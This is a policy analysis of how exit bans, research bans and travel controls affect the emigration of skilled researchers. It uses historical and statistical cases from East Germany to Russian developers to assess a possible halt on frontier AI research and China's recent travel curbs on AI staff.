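A Communist Party report from the Halle district of East Germany in May 1961, published by German History in Documents and Images as *The Causes of Emigration* (1961), attributes some departures to fear that a settlement over West Berlin would close the border and cut people off from their relatives. The report also notes that people often fled after being refused permission to travel. Travel controls on AI researchers could have a similar effect, since a researcher who only wanted to attend a conference may read a refusal as a sign of tighter controls to come.

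Time's *East Germany* (1961) reports that 46,367 people, or about 15,500 a month, sought asylum in the West in the first three months of the year, 40% more than a year earlier. In July, 30,415 people applied for emergency accommodation, almost twice that monthly rate, according to *Berlin before the Wall*, on the website The Berlin Wall. By summer the fear of being trapped in the East was called Torschlusspanik, which Time's article of that title translates as "fear of gate closing". On the day a deputy premier announced secret new measures to stop the refugees, 1,532 people checked into the main reception centre in West Berlin.

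Fear of closure can't explain the whole increase. The Halle report also mentions fear of war, disorganised factories, housing problems and family quarrels. Teachers often waited for the school holidays before they left, so July would have been a busy month in any case. More people left over the whole of 1953, when the main cause was economic and political pressure at home. German History in Documents and Images puts that year's figure at around 330,000, or 27,500 a month, so the rush before the Wall was only slightly larger than an average month in 1953. Some people did leave early in 1961 because they feared closure, but bad policy could produce almost as large an exodus without that fear.

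The monthly totals also do not separate people who would otherwise have stayed from people who would have left later anyway. Both kinds of departure are an equal loss to a government about to impose an exit ban, because the ban would have stopped both.

On 13 August 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, two months after its leader had publicly denied planning to do so. This exit control, enforced by armed guards who shot at people trying to cross, stopped the mass exodus. Annual departures fell below 20,000 during the 1960s, and most of those allowed to leave were of retirement age.

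East Germany had already lost many of its professionals by the time the Wall went up. Time's *Berlin* reports that more than 16,000 engineers had left since 1954, along with 912 university teachers and 5,107 doctors, dentists and vets. At one hydraulic-equipment plant in Saxony, 17 leading engineers left together and took all the blueprints. Some emigrants rebuilt their old workplaces in the West. A cloth manufacturer from Forst reopened in Iserlohn and drew so many of his former workers there that people called the place Little Forst. East German officials blamed organised poaching, but van Melis and Bispinck found few proven cases in the internal files. People mostly heard about jobs from friends, relatives and former colleagues.

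Most of these emigrants were not scientists, and they left a dictatorship, so their rate of departure is a poor guide to how many AI researchers would leave. Their reaction to rumours is probably a better guide. AI researchers would react less strongly if moving meant learning a language, finding a visa and giving up a well-paid job, and more strongly if they already had a job offer abroad.

### German rocket engineers in Egypt

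In the early 1960s several hundred Germans and Austrians built rockets and aircraft for Egypt, which was in conflict with Israel. They took skills they could not fully use at home to a country that was not bound by the same restrictions. The Allies had banned aircraft and rocket development in Germany after 1945. West Germany regained the right to build aircraft in 1955, but only after promising its allies not to manufacture long-range or guided missiles on its own territory, a promise that did not apply to Germans working in Egypt.

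The news digest Daily Alert traces Egypt's rocket programme to Eugen Sänger and Wolfgang Pilz, who worked at a jet propulsion research institute in Stuttgart. In 1959 they offered to develop long-range rockets for the Egyptian government, and in 1961 they recruited 35 experienced German scientists and technicians. Egypt test-fired rockets in July 1962. The programme never produced a reliable guidance system, so the rockets were less of a threat than their range implied.

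Israel responded with violence. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* describes how one scientist escaped an ambush in February 1963, and how agents threatened to kill the project's manager and his daughter. Swiss police arrested two of those agents, and the scandal endangered Israel's effort to improve relations with West Germany. The West German government did little at first. Riegler (2016), in *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahlen*, finds that Austria, whose citizens worked mainly on the aircraft, was similarly passive and showed little sympathy for Israel's position.

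The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay* cites unconfirmed reports that Bonn and other Western governments were quietly arranging better-paid posts elsewhere for German scientists in Egypt. Two of the roughly ten German scientists on the rocket programme had left, and 120 engineers and skilled workers at an aircraft factory had given notice.

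The effort seems to have failed with the lower ranks. The same agency's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* reports that more than 120 new technicians and engineers arrived in about the time it took the old ones to leave. Germans who stayed in Cairo denied that higher pay had lured their colleagues away and boasted of two applicants for every vacancy, according to the agency's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There*.

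The senior scientists were harder to replace. Pilz refused to renew his contract and left Cairo in secret. His lawyer confirmed in *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them* that no German held a senior position in the missile programme after Pilz left. Egypt kept recruiting, but its programme did not recover. A government trying to end the project had to win over perhaps ten people out of 500.

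It isn't clear which pressure made the German scientists leave Egypt. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets* mentions inducements from the German government and industry, but also low morale and Egypt's shortage of foreign currency to pay salaries. The journalist Ronen Bergman, whose account the Jewish Virtual Library quotes, thinks nearly all the scientists accepted the German offers, perhaps because they feared for their lives. A good job offer might have had less effect on people who felt safe and were paid on time.

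The Germans in Egypt worked for a poorer country than the refugees who joined the Manhattan Project did. They could bring designs and experience, but Egypt lacked the electronics industry that a guided missile needs. A non-participating state without chips would have a similar problem, but a rich one with its own data centres would not, and it could probably outbid whatever the researchers' home governments offered to bring them back.

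### Encryption programmers in the 1990s

For most of the 1990s, the United States regulated strong encryption software as a weapon. Americans could write it and sell it at home but needed a licence to export it, because the government wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Of the five cases, this one involved the work most similar to AI research. It is also the only one in which the people affected were prosperous and faced no war, persecution or accusation.

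Vincent Cate, an American programmer, moved to the Caribbean island of Anguilla in 1994 and helped bring internet service there. The next year he offered to house other Americans while they wrote encryption software, which his company would sell worldwide. In a mailing-list discussion, *Anguilla Cypherpunks Meeting* (1995), the law professor Michael Froomkin pointed out that American citizens and green-card holders who did this abroad would break the export rules just as they would at home. Unlike the research ban in the draft AI agreement, the export rules applied to these people wherever they worked.

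*Encryption Expert Says U.S. Laws Led to Renouncing of Citizenship* (Wayner, 1998) reports that in 1998 Cate bought citizenship of Mozambique for about $5,000 and flew to the U.S. consulate in Barbados to renounce his American citizenship. He was setting up a company to handle electronic payments. He did not write the encryption code himself, but he supervised foreigners who did, and as an American he could not lawfully advise them. He found some of his staff locally, including three school-leavers he knew from a computer club he ran on the island.

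Renouncing US citizenship could be slow and make it hard to return, even for a visit. In October 1998, Cate (1998) complained in *My citizenship renunciation made difficult* that the State Department had not approved his application because one of the forms was out of date. Hirschfeld (2005) reports in *FC exile finds home as Caribbean Brit* that the United States later refused him visas to visit his family and to accompany his wife to a kidney operation in the US Virgin Islands. He eventually became a British citizen. Renunciation was also rare. Only 612 people lost US citizenship for any reason in 1996, and the former head of one encryption company told Wayner that leaving "doesn't accomplish much and you give up a lot".

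Companies could get around the encryption rules more easily by hiring abroad than by moving their American staff. Sun Microsystems and C2Net, which made web-server software, opened branches in other countries and hired foreigners to write the encryption there. C2Net had development offices in Anguilla and in Newbury, England, and its president called overseas development essential for anyone who wanted international customers. The American staff stayed where they were, so migration figures would have recorded almost none of this. The firms had to make sure that no American helped the foreign programmers, but this was only an inconvenience because good cryptographers already lived in many countries.

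The export rules weakened as foreign products improved. A bill before the U.S. Senate in 1999 would have allowed immediate exports wherever foreign products of the same strength were generally available, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions. Exporters had argued for years that they were losing the market to competitors because of the controls, and the movement of work abroad helped make this true.

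AI work could move in the same way, through a foreign subsidiary or a contractor. It would be harder to move than encryption work, though, because frontier training needs chips that inspectors have some chance of finding, while a programmer could write and test encryption on an ordinary computer. However, the export rules left American cryptographers free to continue their careers at home. A ban on the research itself would remove that option. Under such a ban, more cryptographers might have gone to Anguilla.

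### Famous cases and missing ones

Historians remember Qian because China built missiles. An equally gifted engineer who went home to a country with no missile programme and spent his life teaching calculus would not come up in debates about talent flight. Anyone who looks only at famous cases will therefore overestimate what one emigrant can do. The studies of German academics avoid much of this error because they start with everyone who lost a post. Moser and colleagues found American patents for only 13 of the 26 chemists who worked in the United States, though the group as a whole seems to have had a large effect.

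Cases where a feared exodus did not happen are just as easy to overlook. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills to hostile states, and paid many of them to stay. If few left, the payments may have worked, or most of the scientists may never have wanted to go. The historical record can also understate how many scientists left, since the most successful evasions may be the ones nobody has written about.

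The historical cases differ most from the proposed controls in the severity of the pressure. Becker, Mukand and Yotzov, in *Persecution, Pogroms and Genocide*, relate the intensity of persecution to patterns of migration across dozens of historical episodes. A rule that closes one line of research but leaves people their homes, their rights and other well-paid work would rank near the bottom of such a scale. Jewish academics in Germany lost their livelihoods and then faced a threat to their lives, yet about a quarter had not emigrated by 1939.

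The figure for AI researchers could be higher, however, because some of the quarter had died and others could not find a country that would take them. In the 1930s American consuls were slow to grant visas, and antisemitism kept many refugees out of university posts. An AI researcher today might have several foreign employers competing to arrange the visa. AI researchers would have far less reason to leave than scientists did in 1933 but much better opportunities abroad, and none of the five cases combines the two. Skilled workers who moved after an ordinary rule change, and Russian software developers after 2022, are closer comparisons.

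## Statistical studies of skilled workers after a rule changed

Some skilled workers leave every year whatever their government does, so the number who leave after a new rule does not show how many left because of it. To estimate that, economists look for a natural experiment, a rule change that affected some people but not similar people. If departures rise among the affected people and stay flat among the others, the rule is the likely cause. The method works only if departures in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule change.

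### Inventors in Michigan

A non-compete agreement is a clause in an employment contract that stops people from joining a competitor, usually for a year or two after they leave. Michigan refused to enforce these agreements from 1905 until 1985, when its legislature rewrote the state's antitrust law and repealed the ban, apparently by accident. Many Michigan firms had probably put such clauses in their contracts anyway, and those clauses became binding.

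*Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) used this accident to test whether non-competes drive inventors out of a state. It compared Michigan with ten states, including California, that did not enforce non-competes during the study period. The sample contains 23,351 patents from 1975 to 1996. An inventor counted as having moved when their next patent came from a different employer in a different state.

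In Michigan, the share of patents that showed a move to one of the ten states rose from 0.24% before the change to 0.32% after it. Among inventors who already lived in the ten states, the equivalent share fell from 0.20% to 0.13%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(0.32 − 0.24) − (0.13 − 0.20) = 0.15 percentage points

Michigan's rate was therefore about twice what it would have been had it followed the other states. Nearly half of that estimate comes from the fall in those other states. This is the study's main weakness, because something unrelated to Michigan may have kept inventors in California and Connecticut in those years. Marx and colleagues still found an effect without those two states. They found none when they ran the same test on Ohio and other states where no such law had changed. Transfers within the same company, which a non-compete does not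 restrict, did not rise either.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The sample average implies only about 50 moves in total, and a regression that adjusts for industry, year and patenting history gives an effect more than twice as large as the simple comparison does.

Some of these inventors might have left Michigan anyway. Moves to states that enforced non-competes fell after 1985, so the rule seems to have changed where people went as well as how many left. Under a halt, a researcher who would have moved from San Francisco to London could instead go to a non-participating country. Total emigration would not change, but the regime would lose someone it could have monitored.

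Non-competes, like controls on researchers, limit whom people may work for. California's courts also refuse to enforce non-competes signed in other states, much as a country outside the regime would ignore a foreign research ban. But an engineer can move from Detroit to San Francisco without getting a visa or learning a new language. And because nobody saw the change coming, the study cannot measure how many people would leave before a rule took effect.

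### Whether the best inventors were likelier to go

Marx and colleagues also split the inventors by how many collaborators they had and how often other patents cited their work. The results differed clearly by number of collaborators. Among Michigan inventors with more collaborators than the median, the share of patents showing a move rose from 0.21% to 0.51%. Among the rest, it fell slightly, from 0.25% to 0.22%.

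The result for citations is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Emigration rose less among Michigan's highly cited inventors (0.27% to 0.31%) than among its less cited ones (0.20% to 0.33%). The highly cited group looks more affected only because emigration by highly cited inventors in the comparison states fell by more than half. Excluding California and Connecticut brings the pattern closer to the paper's claim, since emigration then rises from 0.08% to 0.15% for the highly cited and doesn't change for the others, but this leaves very few moves. The regression estimates for the two groups overlap widely.

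Well-connected people may hear about more jobs. The Jewish academics whom Becker and colleagues studied also followed their contacts, under much worse conditions. Frontier AI researchers work in large teams and change employers often, so many probably have such contacts.

Top inventors move between countries more often than ordinary ones, but the great majority stay. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Makes an Inventor a Superstar?*, 4.6% of the top 1% of inventors move internationally, compared with 0.6% of the bottom 95%.

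### Taxes, citizens and foreigners

Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, studied how income tax rates affect the migration of top inventors. According to their summary of the work, *How tax rates influence the migration of superstar inventors*, they used patent records from 1977 to 2003 from the European and US patent offices and the international filing system. A change in the top tax rate matters more to the very best inventors, who are more likely to pay it, than to slightly less successful inventors in the same country, so the study uses the less successful inventors as a comparison group.

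The results are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in the number of top inventors in a country when the share of extra income they keep after tax changes by 1%. The elasticity is about 0.03 for domestic inventors and about 1 for foreign ones. If a government raises its top tax rate from 40% to 46%, inventors keep 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, which is 10% less. A country with 1,000 domestic and 1,000 foreign top inventors would then have about three fewer domestic inventors and about 100 fewer foreign ones. Those 100 include people who never came as well as people who left.

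Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors responded more strongly to taxes if they worked for multinational companies, and less strongly if their employer did a large share of its research in the country. The second effect might keep AI researchers in place under an ordinary tax rise, because their employers concentrate frontier work in a few cities, but a halt would end that work.

The main weakness of the tax studies is that a government that cuts taxes on high incomes may also try to attract star scientists with grants or new laboratories, and the whole effect would then be attributed to the tax cut. Taxes also don't restrict what researchers can work on, as controls on AI researchers would. A researcher who would not emigrate for 10% more pay might still emigrate to continue a line of research.

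### Fears and departures during the China Initiative

In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Many of its academic cases concerned scientists of Chinese origin who had not disclosed links with Chinese institutions on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the department openly investigated about 150 academics and criminally charged two dozen.

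Xie and colleagues used the addresses on scientific papers to identify scientists who had left the United States. They counted authors with common Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later published only from abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief by Stanford's SCCEI on the final version of the study, gives a total of 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. The brief reports a 75% increase in departures after the China Initiative began.

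But departures were already rising quickly, so some of that increase would have happened anyway. The 2022 version lists moves to China by year and field, and adding up the fields gives 370 moves in 2010, 914 in 2017 and 1,490 in 2021. Moves grew by about 14% a year before the Initiative and 13% a year after it began. If they would otherwise have kept growing at 14% a year, the Initiative added none. If they would have kept growing by the same number each year, the Initiative added about 500 of the 4,940 moves from 2018 to 2021. In engineering and computer science, the field closest to AI, growth rose slightly, from 12% to 14% a year.

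The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. A comparison with scientists from India or Europe in the same departments would have shown how much of the increase came from general conditions in American science. China was also spending heavily to attract researchers throughout the period. The pandemic disrupted travel in the last two years, which may have prevented departures that the Initiative would otherwise have caused. *Building a Wall Around Science* estimates a 10% higher exit rate, which suggests that the effect was real but modest.

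Stated fears were far more common than departures. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Junior academics and holders of federal grants were especially likely to have considered leaving. But 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, and Xie and colleagues describe the number who had returned to China as very small relative to the whole population.

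They also warn that the survey probably exaggerates the harm. People who felt threatened had more reason to reply, and respondents knew what the survey was for. Thinking about leaving also takes no commitment, so similar answers from AI researchers would be a poor guide to how many would emigrate.

Some of those who left were important to AI. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and by 2022 was running an AI institute at Peking University. Nobody can tell from the yearly totals whether he would have left without the Initiative.

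Other scientists stayed but did less of the work under scrutiny. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. It reports that scientists with earlier Chinese collaborations published less in the life sciences afterwards. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. This is a loss for a government that wants more science, but officials would welcome it under a halt if researchers became more cautious than the rules required.

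### Stem cell scientists after 2001

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Research on newer lines remained legal with other funding. Unlike the rules above, this one restricted a particular field because of what the research involved.

At least one prominent scientist, Roger Pedersen, decided to leave before the announcement. He moved from San Francisco to Britain at about the time of Bush's speech and gave political uncertainty about his research as a main reason. His decision shows that the prospect of a rule can be enough to make someone leave, but he was unusually well known and may have found a post abroad more easily than most scientists would.

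Four years later, Aaron Levine, a policy researcher then at Princeton, compared survey responses from 365 stem cell scientists and 1,029 biomedical scientists in less controversial fields in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006). Among laboratory heads, 34% of the stem cell scientists said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others. Working in a state with its own restrictions added about one point to stem cell scientists' likelihood of leaving, on a ten-point scale.

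California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes another part of Levine's survey, in which stem cell laboratory heads were 5.3 times as likely as their peers to have received a job offer from another country in the past year. But the survey recorded offers and intentions, with no equivalent figures from before 2001. Stem cell research was a fashionable new field, so its leaders might have received more offers than other biologists even without funding limits. Only about a third of the stem cell scientists contacted gave usable replies, and those thinking of leaving may have been more likely to answer.

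Publication records show no lasting exodus of human embryonic stem cell researchers. Moves abroad rose in 2003, by an amount that could be chance, and soon fell back. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted papers rather than moves. From 1999 to 2010, American scientists contributed to 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 29% for other stem cell research and 34% for RNA interference, a genetics field that began at about the same time. The funding limits therefore had no clear overall effect on the American share. Furman, Murray and Stern did find an effect, but it weakened in later years.

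The most likely reason is that scientists had an alternative inside the United States. California voters approved about $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, and several other states offered smaller sums. From about 2007, output grew quickly in the states that had funded the field early and fell in those that never did. These states may have chosen to fund stem cells because they already had strong laboratories, so the money may not explain the whole difference.

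### Work that moved without the workers

American stem cell scientists also continued some restricted work through colleagues abroad. Vakili and colleagues found that almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors. American scientists in the field worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy*, studied the creation of new cell lines, the work that the funding rule affected most, and concluded that American researchers used foreign partners to take advantage of more permissive rules.

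The limits also encouraged competitors. People working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance gave them a chance to make a difference in the field, according to a researcher quoted by Vakili and colleagues. Belrose predicted a similar reaction to an AI pause.

Companies can move work abroad on a larger scale. The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled foreigners for a limited period, and a tighter cap in 2004 forced many employers to do without some of the people they wanted. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2020) linked visa records to data on American multinationals and their foreign affiliates, and compared companies that relied heavily on H-1B visas with companies that did not. The companies that relied heavily on the visas increased employment at their foreign affiliates 27% more than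 the others, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020).

Glennon estimates that companies hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa the government refused. The figure was 0.9 at the most globalised companies, which already had foreign offices where they could add staff. The estimate depends on the assumption that companies with many visa holders would otherwise have grown abroad at the same pace as the rest. Software companies that relied on Indian engineers, for example, might have expanded in India anyway.

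As with C2Net's encryption work, this didn't require anyone to emigrate from the United States, so a regime that monitored only its borders would have missed it.

### Russian software developers after February 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a shock to skilled workers rather than a rule about their work, but it is useful here because it happened quickly and because software developers are closer to AI researchers than chemists or Michigan car engineers are. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) began with 15,543 active developers who had listed a Russian location on the code-sharing site GitHub in February 2021. He checked their profiles again in June and November 2022, along with those of 19,808 developers in ten other countries in the region, such as Poland and Romania.

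By November, 11.1% of the Russian group listed a new country, compared with 2.8% of the others. Another 13.2% of the Russian group had removed their location or replaced it with a meaningless one, compared with 2.4% of the others. Some of these people had probably left Russia, and some had probably stayed but no longer wanted foreign clients to know where they were. The profiles are unverified, so a few of the 11.1% may never have moved.

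Wachs had no data on where people were just before the invasion, so some of the moves in his first check may have happened in 2021. This is less of a problem for the change between June and November, when the share listing a new country rose by another 3.7 percentage points in Russia and 0.5 points elsewhere. Those months included Russia's partial mobilisation of reservists.

The people who left were somewhat more productive and much better connected. They made up 11.1% of the group but had made 14% of its code contributions in 2019 and 2020. On average they had 3.6 collaborators in Russia, compared with 1.4 for those who stayed, and 43% had worked with developers in other countries, compared with 24%. They moved to many different countries. The largest share, 12%, went to the United States, but slightly more went to Georgia and Armenia combined.

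Like the encryption programmers, most of these developers could take their work with them, and many could probably keep their clients. But few of the places where they settled have the chips that frontier AI researchers would need.

### Comparing the effects

The studies measure different things, so the figures in the table show what happened in each case and cannot rank the rules by strength.

| Study | What changed | Result | Compared with |
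|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | Non-competes became enforceable in Michigan | Patents showing a move to states without them rose from 0.24% to 0.32% | A fall from 0.20% to 0.13% in those states |
| Akcigit and colleagues | Top earners keep 10% less of extra income | About 10% fewer foreign top inventors | About 0.3% fewer domestic ones |
| Xie and colleagues | China Initiative | Moves to China grew 13% a year | 14% a year before it |
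| Levine | US limits on stem cell funding | 34% of laboratory heads likely to leave their institution | 21% in other fields |
| Vakili and colleagues | US limits on stem cell funding | US scientists on 34% of papers | 29% and 34% in two similar fields |
| Glennon | Tighter cap on US skilled-worker visas | 0.4 hires abroad per refused visa | 0.9 at the most globalised companies |
| Wachs | Invasion of Ukraine | 11.1% of Russian developers list a new country | 2.8% in nearby countries |

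Foreigners seem much more likely than citizens to respond to an ordinary change in policy. They have already moved once, and they often have the right to live and work in a second country. The choice of country also depends on personal background. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* finds that China appealed to American scientists in many fields, but largely only to those of Chinese descent.

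How this affects a halt depends on which countries join. If the United States acted alone, its Chinese researchers could go home and continue their work. If China joined too, they would face the same ban at home and would have to move to a third country to escape it. Citizens will also leave their own country if conditions become bad enough, as the Russian developers did.

Productive workers left at higher rates than average in some of these studies, but the difference was modest. The Russian emigrants' share of the code was about 1.3 times their share of the group. None of the studies found anything close to the earlier illustration, in which a core team left together and took away 0.6% of the staff but a fifth of the core. However, the studies mostly record people deciding one at a time, and an offer to a whole team might produce a different pattern. Age and position also matter. In Levine's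 survey, laboratory heads who had tenure or were over 55 were less likely to plan a move.

When people can escape a rule without leaving their country, many seem to prefer that. Michigan's inventors could move to California, and so could stem cell scientists who wanted public money. A nationwide research ban would remove the option of moving to another state. Some who would have gone to California might then emigrate and others might change fields, but none of these studies shows how many would do each.

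### Why a criminal ban could have different effects

None of the rules in the table made research a crime. Michigan's employers could sue an inventor, and the US government withheld money from stem cell scientists but did not forbid their work. The China Initiative led to criminal charges, but mostly over what scientists had disclosed, not the experiments they ran. A ban would give researchers a stronger reason to leave than any of these measures, while an agreement among many countries would give them fewer places to go. Nobody can estimate the combined effect by scaling up a tax elasticity, because elasticities describe how people respond to small changes.

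The closest case to such a ban comes from stem cell data outside the United States. Vakili and colleagues class ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, as constrained. Such countries typically made research on human embryonic stem cells illegal but allowed other stem cell work. From 1999 to 2010, the ten countries produced 11% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells and 28% of those on other stem cells. The 34 countries with permissive rules produced 54% and 43%, respectively.

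Countries that legally banned embryo research did much less of it, while relatively more took place elsewhere. But the figures do not show whether German scientists emigrated, changed topic or had never wanted to work on embryos, and a country that bans such research may have fewer scientists interested in it to begin with. Dozens of other countries also still allowed the research, a situation that a broad AI agreement would try to prevent.

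Exit controls are even harder to study this way because only one group in these studies lived under them. Ukraine barred young men from leaving after the invasion, and open-source developers are mostly young men. By November 2022, 4.2% of the Ukrainian developers in Wachs's data listed a new country, not far above the 2.8% in neighbouring countries at peace. Wachs suggests that the ban may explain this, but so may a widespread wish to help defend the country. A government that stopped its AI researchers from leaving could not count on a similar wish to help.

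## Travel and work controls in China, Taiwan and South Korea

China already restricts foreign travel by some of its AI researchers, which is the closest existing example of exit controls on the people a halt would cover. The restrictions appeared in stages between early 2025 and September 2026. Two are published law, and the others are known only through press reports, mostly based on unnamed sources.

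| Date | Measure | People covered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers | Press reports |
| March 2025 | Employer holds passports | Some DeepSeek staff | Press reports |
| May 2026 | Official approval before foreign travel | Selected people at private AI firms | Press reports |
| 1 July 2026 | Ban on transferring controlled technology by sending staff abroad | Investors, including individuals | Published law |
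| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans | Citizens who break technology export rules and may endanger security | Published law |
| 28 September 2026 | Official approval before relatives travel | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Press reports |

### From advice to approval

China began by advising its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the US. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials feared AI experts might reveal confidential information abroad, or that a foreign government might detain executives as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, the vice-chairwoman of Huawei, at American request in 2018. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, there was no formal ban, and the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province.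 People who travelled anyway had to give detailed reports of their contacts when they returned, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

The same month, the technology news site The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key employees. According to NDTV, the purpose was to stop research staff from leaving the country without approval. But The Decoder points out that nobody confirmed whether the company or the government had ordered this. It is also unconfirmed how many of DeepSeek's 130 or so employees were affected. A company might hold passports on its own initiative, to stop rivals from poaching its staff.

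Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported on 26 May 2026 that selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed state approval before any trip abroad. Some AI engineers previously had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need approval. China had long applied similar restrictions to nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned firms, but extending them to private companies was new.

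The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes top researchers at many companies handing in their passports. It cites Bloomberg for this, but Bloomberg's report mentions passport collection only at state-owned enterprises. The evidence for passport collection at private AI firms is therefore still limited to DeepSeek.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement had spread to some families. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) explains that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need permission even for short trips, and that officials plan to add more people over time. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that government departments had already told several specialists about the requirement. A researcher whose family stays at home has a strong reason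 to return, so controlling relatives' travel makes it safer for officials to approve the researcher's own trips.

### How officials choose people

According to Bloomberg, officials decide whom to cover by judging each person's importance to the country, rather than by seniority or employer. This lets them include a junior engineer with an important idea and leave out a vice-president who only manages budgets. But someone trying to avoid the list can't tell which promotion or paper would put them on it. Under a rule based on rank, an engineer could work abroad before reaching the rank that triggers the control.

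Very little is known about the approval process. Bloomberg's sources refer only to "relevant authorities", and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not answer its questions. The reports do not cover how many people are on the list, how long a decision takes, the grounds for refusal, whether a refusal can be appealed, or whether someone who moved to less sensitive work would come off the list.

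The effect of the approval requirement depends mostly on how often officials refuse. If they approve nearly every conference trip, the requirement is mainly a nuisance and a way to keep track of people, but if they refuse most requests, it amounts to an exit ban. In the model of a researcher's decision, the two cases imply very different values of *p*, the chance that officials stop an attempt to leave. No published figure shows which case applies.

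### The two published orders

The first order, State Council Order 837, covers investment abroad. Article 13, as translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), bars investors from transferring export-banned technology by sending technical staff to other countries, arranging for people to work there, or giving guidance or training across borders. Transferring restricted technology requires permission. The order counts both companies and resident individuals as investors, so it would cover an engineer who founded a start-up abroad. It may not cover an engineer who only took a job with a foreign company, since that is not obviously an investment.

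Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read Article 13 as aimed at disguised technology exports, which they say are common in foreign investment. They advise AI companies to check whether overseas teams can access domestic systems or model parameters. The order therefore covers remote work, which border checks would miss and which the draft agreement on superintelligence also tries to cover. The order's fines are small by the standards of frontier AI. A manager directly responsible for a prohibited investment can be fined at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), although the company can lose its unlawful gains and up to 10% of the money it invested.

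The second order, Order 841, took effect on 15 September and can be used to keep a person in the country. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. Article 4 lets commerce officials and other authorities bar a citizen from leaving if that person has broken rules such as those on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Bans for other offences under the article last from six months to three years, but the technology provision sets no term.

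Lawyers disagree about how far the order reaches. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, argue that an exit ban requires an actual violation, and that officials cannot impose one merely because of someone's occupation or employer. They also say the order creates no general system of exit approval. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese organisation that specialises in export controls, finds a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if no specific export rule has been broken. The wording of the technology provision favours Song and Guan, but the difference may matter little in practice, because an older law already lets the authorities stop any citizen whose departure may endanger national security or interests.

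The authorities must normally tell the person in writing why they imposed the ban and how to challenge it. They can skip this if notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception that could cover many AI cases. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP in the report carried by The New Indian Express that outsiders would not know how China uses the power until there were cases. China's internet regulator said ordinary travellers had nothing to fear, according to ABC News.

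The approval requirement reported in May therefore doesn't appear in either order. Unlike Article 4, it applies to people who have broken no rule. The September law is a separate control and doesn't prove that China requires its AI researchers to ask before travelling.

China published Order 841 on 31 July, about six weeks before it took effect. The authorities could still have stopped anyone who tried to leave during those weeks, because they already had the broader power under the older law.

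### Manus

These powers can affect companies that have already left China, such as the AI start-up Manus. Two Chinese nationals founded Manus in Beijing, and it moved its headquarters to Singapore, partly to avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI and partly to reach foreign markets (Prior, 2026, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*). In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion.

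Chinese officials investigated Manus's sale to Meta as a possible loss of technology and talent. In March 2026 they barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, according to press reports that CISTEC cites. The Financial Times reported that the ban covered two co-founders. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the government demanded in April that Meta unwind the purchase. Bloomberg reported in May that requiring other researchers to get approval for travel was not necessarily a response to the Manus case, although both reflected the same worry about leaks.

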